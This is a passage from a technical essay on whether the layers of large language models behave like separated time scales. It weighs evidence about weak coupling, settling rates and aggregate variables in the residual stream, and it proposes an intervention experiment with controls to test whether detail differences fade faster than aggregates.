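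There is little evidence that groups of stream entries are weakly coupled. In many layers of OLMo and Llama, the entries that link several groups have more influence than average. Sharp attention can make distant tokens nearly independent within a layer, as in the metastable clusters, but those are groups of tokens, not of entries. Weak coupling would also not guarantee that one number is enough to describe each group. Bousquet and Slotine point out that the members of a group may act only as a group if the coupling is both weak and low-rank, where low-rank means that the rest of the system responds to only a few combinations of the members. If later layers read ten different combinations of a group's entries, the group may need ten aggregate variables, however weak the coupling.

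Fast settling is more plausible, at least for some disturbances. Gupta and colleagues found that an inserted state can lose its effect over later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts also cite work by Jacobs and colleagues (2026) on a large image transformer, in which disturbances corrected themselves and states converged in direction. Bousquet and Slotine's analysis also covers fast variables that keep fluctuating, provided the fluctuations average out quickly, so rotating modes are not an obstacle in themselves. But these results do not give a settling rate for any particular group of entries in a large language model.

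The evidence for a gap between rates is weaker still. It comes mainly from the six-layer models of Haggi-Mani and Rish, in which only the fastest mode has a clearly separate decay rate. According to the fitted decay lengths, when 1 per cent of the fastest mode is left, 23 per cent of the next fastest remains. The difference is real but much smaller than in the chain.

Transformers partly meet the requirement that groups persist. The coordinates of states seem to change slowly, and the communities of entries shift gradually with depth, but the rule that acts on them may change faster. For a computer service, Casamayor Pujol and colleagues require the aggregate to settle much faster than the environment changes. A transformer's weights change at every layer, so it fails a literal reading of this requirement, but it could still have groups that we can follow across layers.

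The communities that Fernando and Guitchounts found may not be the right groups to follow. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the reduced description of the Jacobian, which maps sums to sums, changes most in the layers where communities reorganise most. They found no consistent relationship. The correlation for the description's largest singular value was 0.39 in Gemma and −0.09 in Llama, and for the share of the Jacobian that the description captures, it was −0.17 in Gemma and −0.36 in Llama.

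Finally, a few dozen layers leave room for one gap between time scales if the details settle within about ten or twenty layers. Bousquet and Slotine expect the required ratios to multiply from level to level, so a hierarchy would need many more layers. In their building example, the critical coupling of 0.20 corresponds to a factor of about five, so two such gaps would need a factor of 25 and three a factor of 125. The layer count may also overstate the number of statistically distinguishable states that the residual stream passes through. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) argues that it is a poor guide to this number, although a low number does not mean that the model uses only a few layers.

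### The case for depth and the case against

Depth is most likely to stand in for separated time scales in the later layers, where neighbouring layers have similar coordinates and disturbances are less likely to grow before they shrink. Kim and Lim found that joint computation in Pythia-410M is concentrated in a band of early interior layers. Across seven models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to have less joint computation. A fairly steady rule might therefore govern a group of variables that forms near the middle for the next 10 or 15 layers.

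A few directions dominate the Jacobian product, which also counts in favour of depth, especially since this depends partly on how the layers combine. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this by giving every layer random coordinates while keeping its eigenvalues and the shape of its non-normal part. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo. If the layers' coordinates were unrelated to begin with, this change should have made little difference, so in OLMo at least, something about the coordinates carries over between layers. The 32-number model of GPT-2-large also shows that a short description can predict some effects of an intervention almost perfectly.

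The case against this is that there are few layers, each has its own weights, neighbouring layers often depend strongly on one another, and no one has shown a gap between time scales in a large language model. The later layers look orderly, but the skipping experiments suggest that they do little to correct earlier errors, and a layer that ignores a disturbance passes it on through the residual addition. The steadiest layers may therefore be where the least settling takes place. The early layers respond more strongly, but their rule also changes more from one layer to the next.

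Small steps make the states of neighbouring layers similar whether or not time scales are separated, so this similarity does not help to decide whether they are. *DepthBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that neighbouring deep layers have increasingly similar states, and reports larger and less smooth changes in two newer kinds of residual architecture. The similarity between later layers may therefore depend on ordinary residual addition.

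For a whole transformer, I find no support strong enough to outweigh these objections. A more realistic possibility is that a single group settles over part of the depth, which severability could detect.

### Lost directions and valid aggregates

Even if all but a few directions really shrank for each text, this local result would not be enough to give one aggregate for all texts. Suppose a network uses three numbers, p, q and s, and outputs p if s is positive and q if s is negative. For any one text, small disturbances affect the output only through p or only through q, so the Jacobian has rank one and a single direction survives. But a summary that works for all texts needs p, q and the sign of s.

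*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) offers a way to measure what a summary leaves out, given the questions it should answer. The summary's leakage is the difference between the true answers and those from the most uncertain distribution that fits the summary. In the original chain, a group's total can have high leakage for questions about single states just after an intervention, but it has almost no leakage five steps later.

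The leakage depends on the questions asked and the interventions permitted. A summary of a transformer's state may predict the sentiment of a text well but fail on arithmetic. For a simple chain of processing stages, Casamayor Pujol and colleagues prove that the total number of jobs is a valid aggregate for changes in load, but that no valid aggregate exists, by their definition, for changes in the capacity of the first or last stage. Allowing more interventions can rule out aggregates but cannot create them. Nettasinghe and Joseph's model of GPT-2-large covers only interventions along chosen concept directions, so we can't assume its results hold for other interventions.

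### A direct test

A better experiment would set the same aggregate in several different ways and check whether the differences die out. It could work as follows.

1. Choose a group of variables and an aggregate, such as a weighted sum, using one set of texts. Choose the matching group at each later layer in the same way.
2. On new texts, stop at layer l and set the aggregate to one value through several different detailed states. Take the details from real texts where possible, and leave the rest of the stream alone. Then repeat this for a second value.
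3. Run the remaining layers normally, without holding anything fixed.
4. At every later layer, measure the distance between runs that started with the same aggregate but different details. Also measure the distance between the average states for the two aggregate values.

The first distance should fall much faster than the second. For the chains, the percentages that remain are:

| Steps | Details, original chain | Aggregate, original chain | Details, alternating groups | Aggregate, alternating groups |
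|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 96 | 30 | 39 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 92 | 11 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 89 | 4 | 6 |

In the alternating chain, the details fade, but the aggregate fades almost as fast. If an experiment measured only the details, this would wrongly look like a success. Measuring only the final output could also hide the difference, so the experiment needs to record every layer. Casamayor Pujol and colleagues found a similar problem with services. When one has to estimate the relevant aggregate from data, one can tell that it is inadequate only from the response over time, not from the long-run response.

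For a 32-layer model, one could set the aggregate at layer 8 and require the differences in detail to fall below 10 per cent by layer 16, with at least half of the aggregate's effect left after the last layer. These criteria correspond to a rate ratio of about ten. This threshold is partly a choice, and a less demanding application could accept a lower ratio. One should also check the answers on several tasks, including arithmetic.

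Several controls are necessary:

- An untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture does by itself. With small updates, it will probably preserve the details and the aggregate about equally well.
- Random groups of the same sizes show whether the choice of group matters, as it did in the power-grid simulation by Yu and colleagues.
- The initial differences in detail and in the aggregate should have equal lengths. Otherwise one could look more persistent only because it started out larger. Differences between real states would be a fairer comparison than the random vectors that Kim and Lim used.
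- Separate results for each starting layer would prevent a few unusual layers from deciding the outcome. *DepthBench* finds that the first few layers matter so much in almost all architectures that they can dominate an average over the whole model.

The result would support depth if the trained model met the threshold on new texts but the random groups and the untrained model did not. It would count against depth if the details and the aggregate faded together, if the details persisted, or if random groups did just as well. If the groups had to be chosen anew for every text, success would support a local approximation, but not a common set of aggregate variables. Success for only one group, or only between layers 15 and 25, would support a use of aggregation limited to that group or those layers. A failure would count only against the groups tested, so it would be more convincing if several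 ways of choosing them all failed.

Earlier experiments have carried out parts of this test. Haggi-Mani and Rish come closest for standard transformers, but each of their disturbances changed one symbol along one mode. Nettasinghe and Joseph did not produce the same concept strength through different detailed states. Park and Rusch saw the rest of the state follow the slow mode, as hoped, but in a model that applies the same rule repeatedly. None of these experiments compared different detailed states with the same aggregate value, and the test depends on that comparison.
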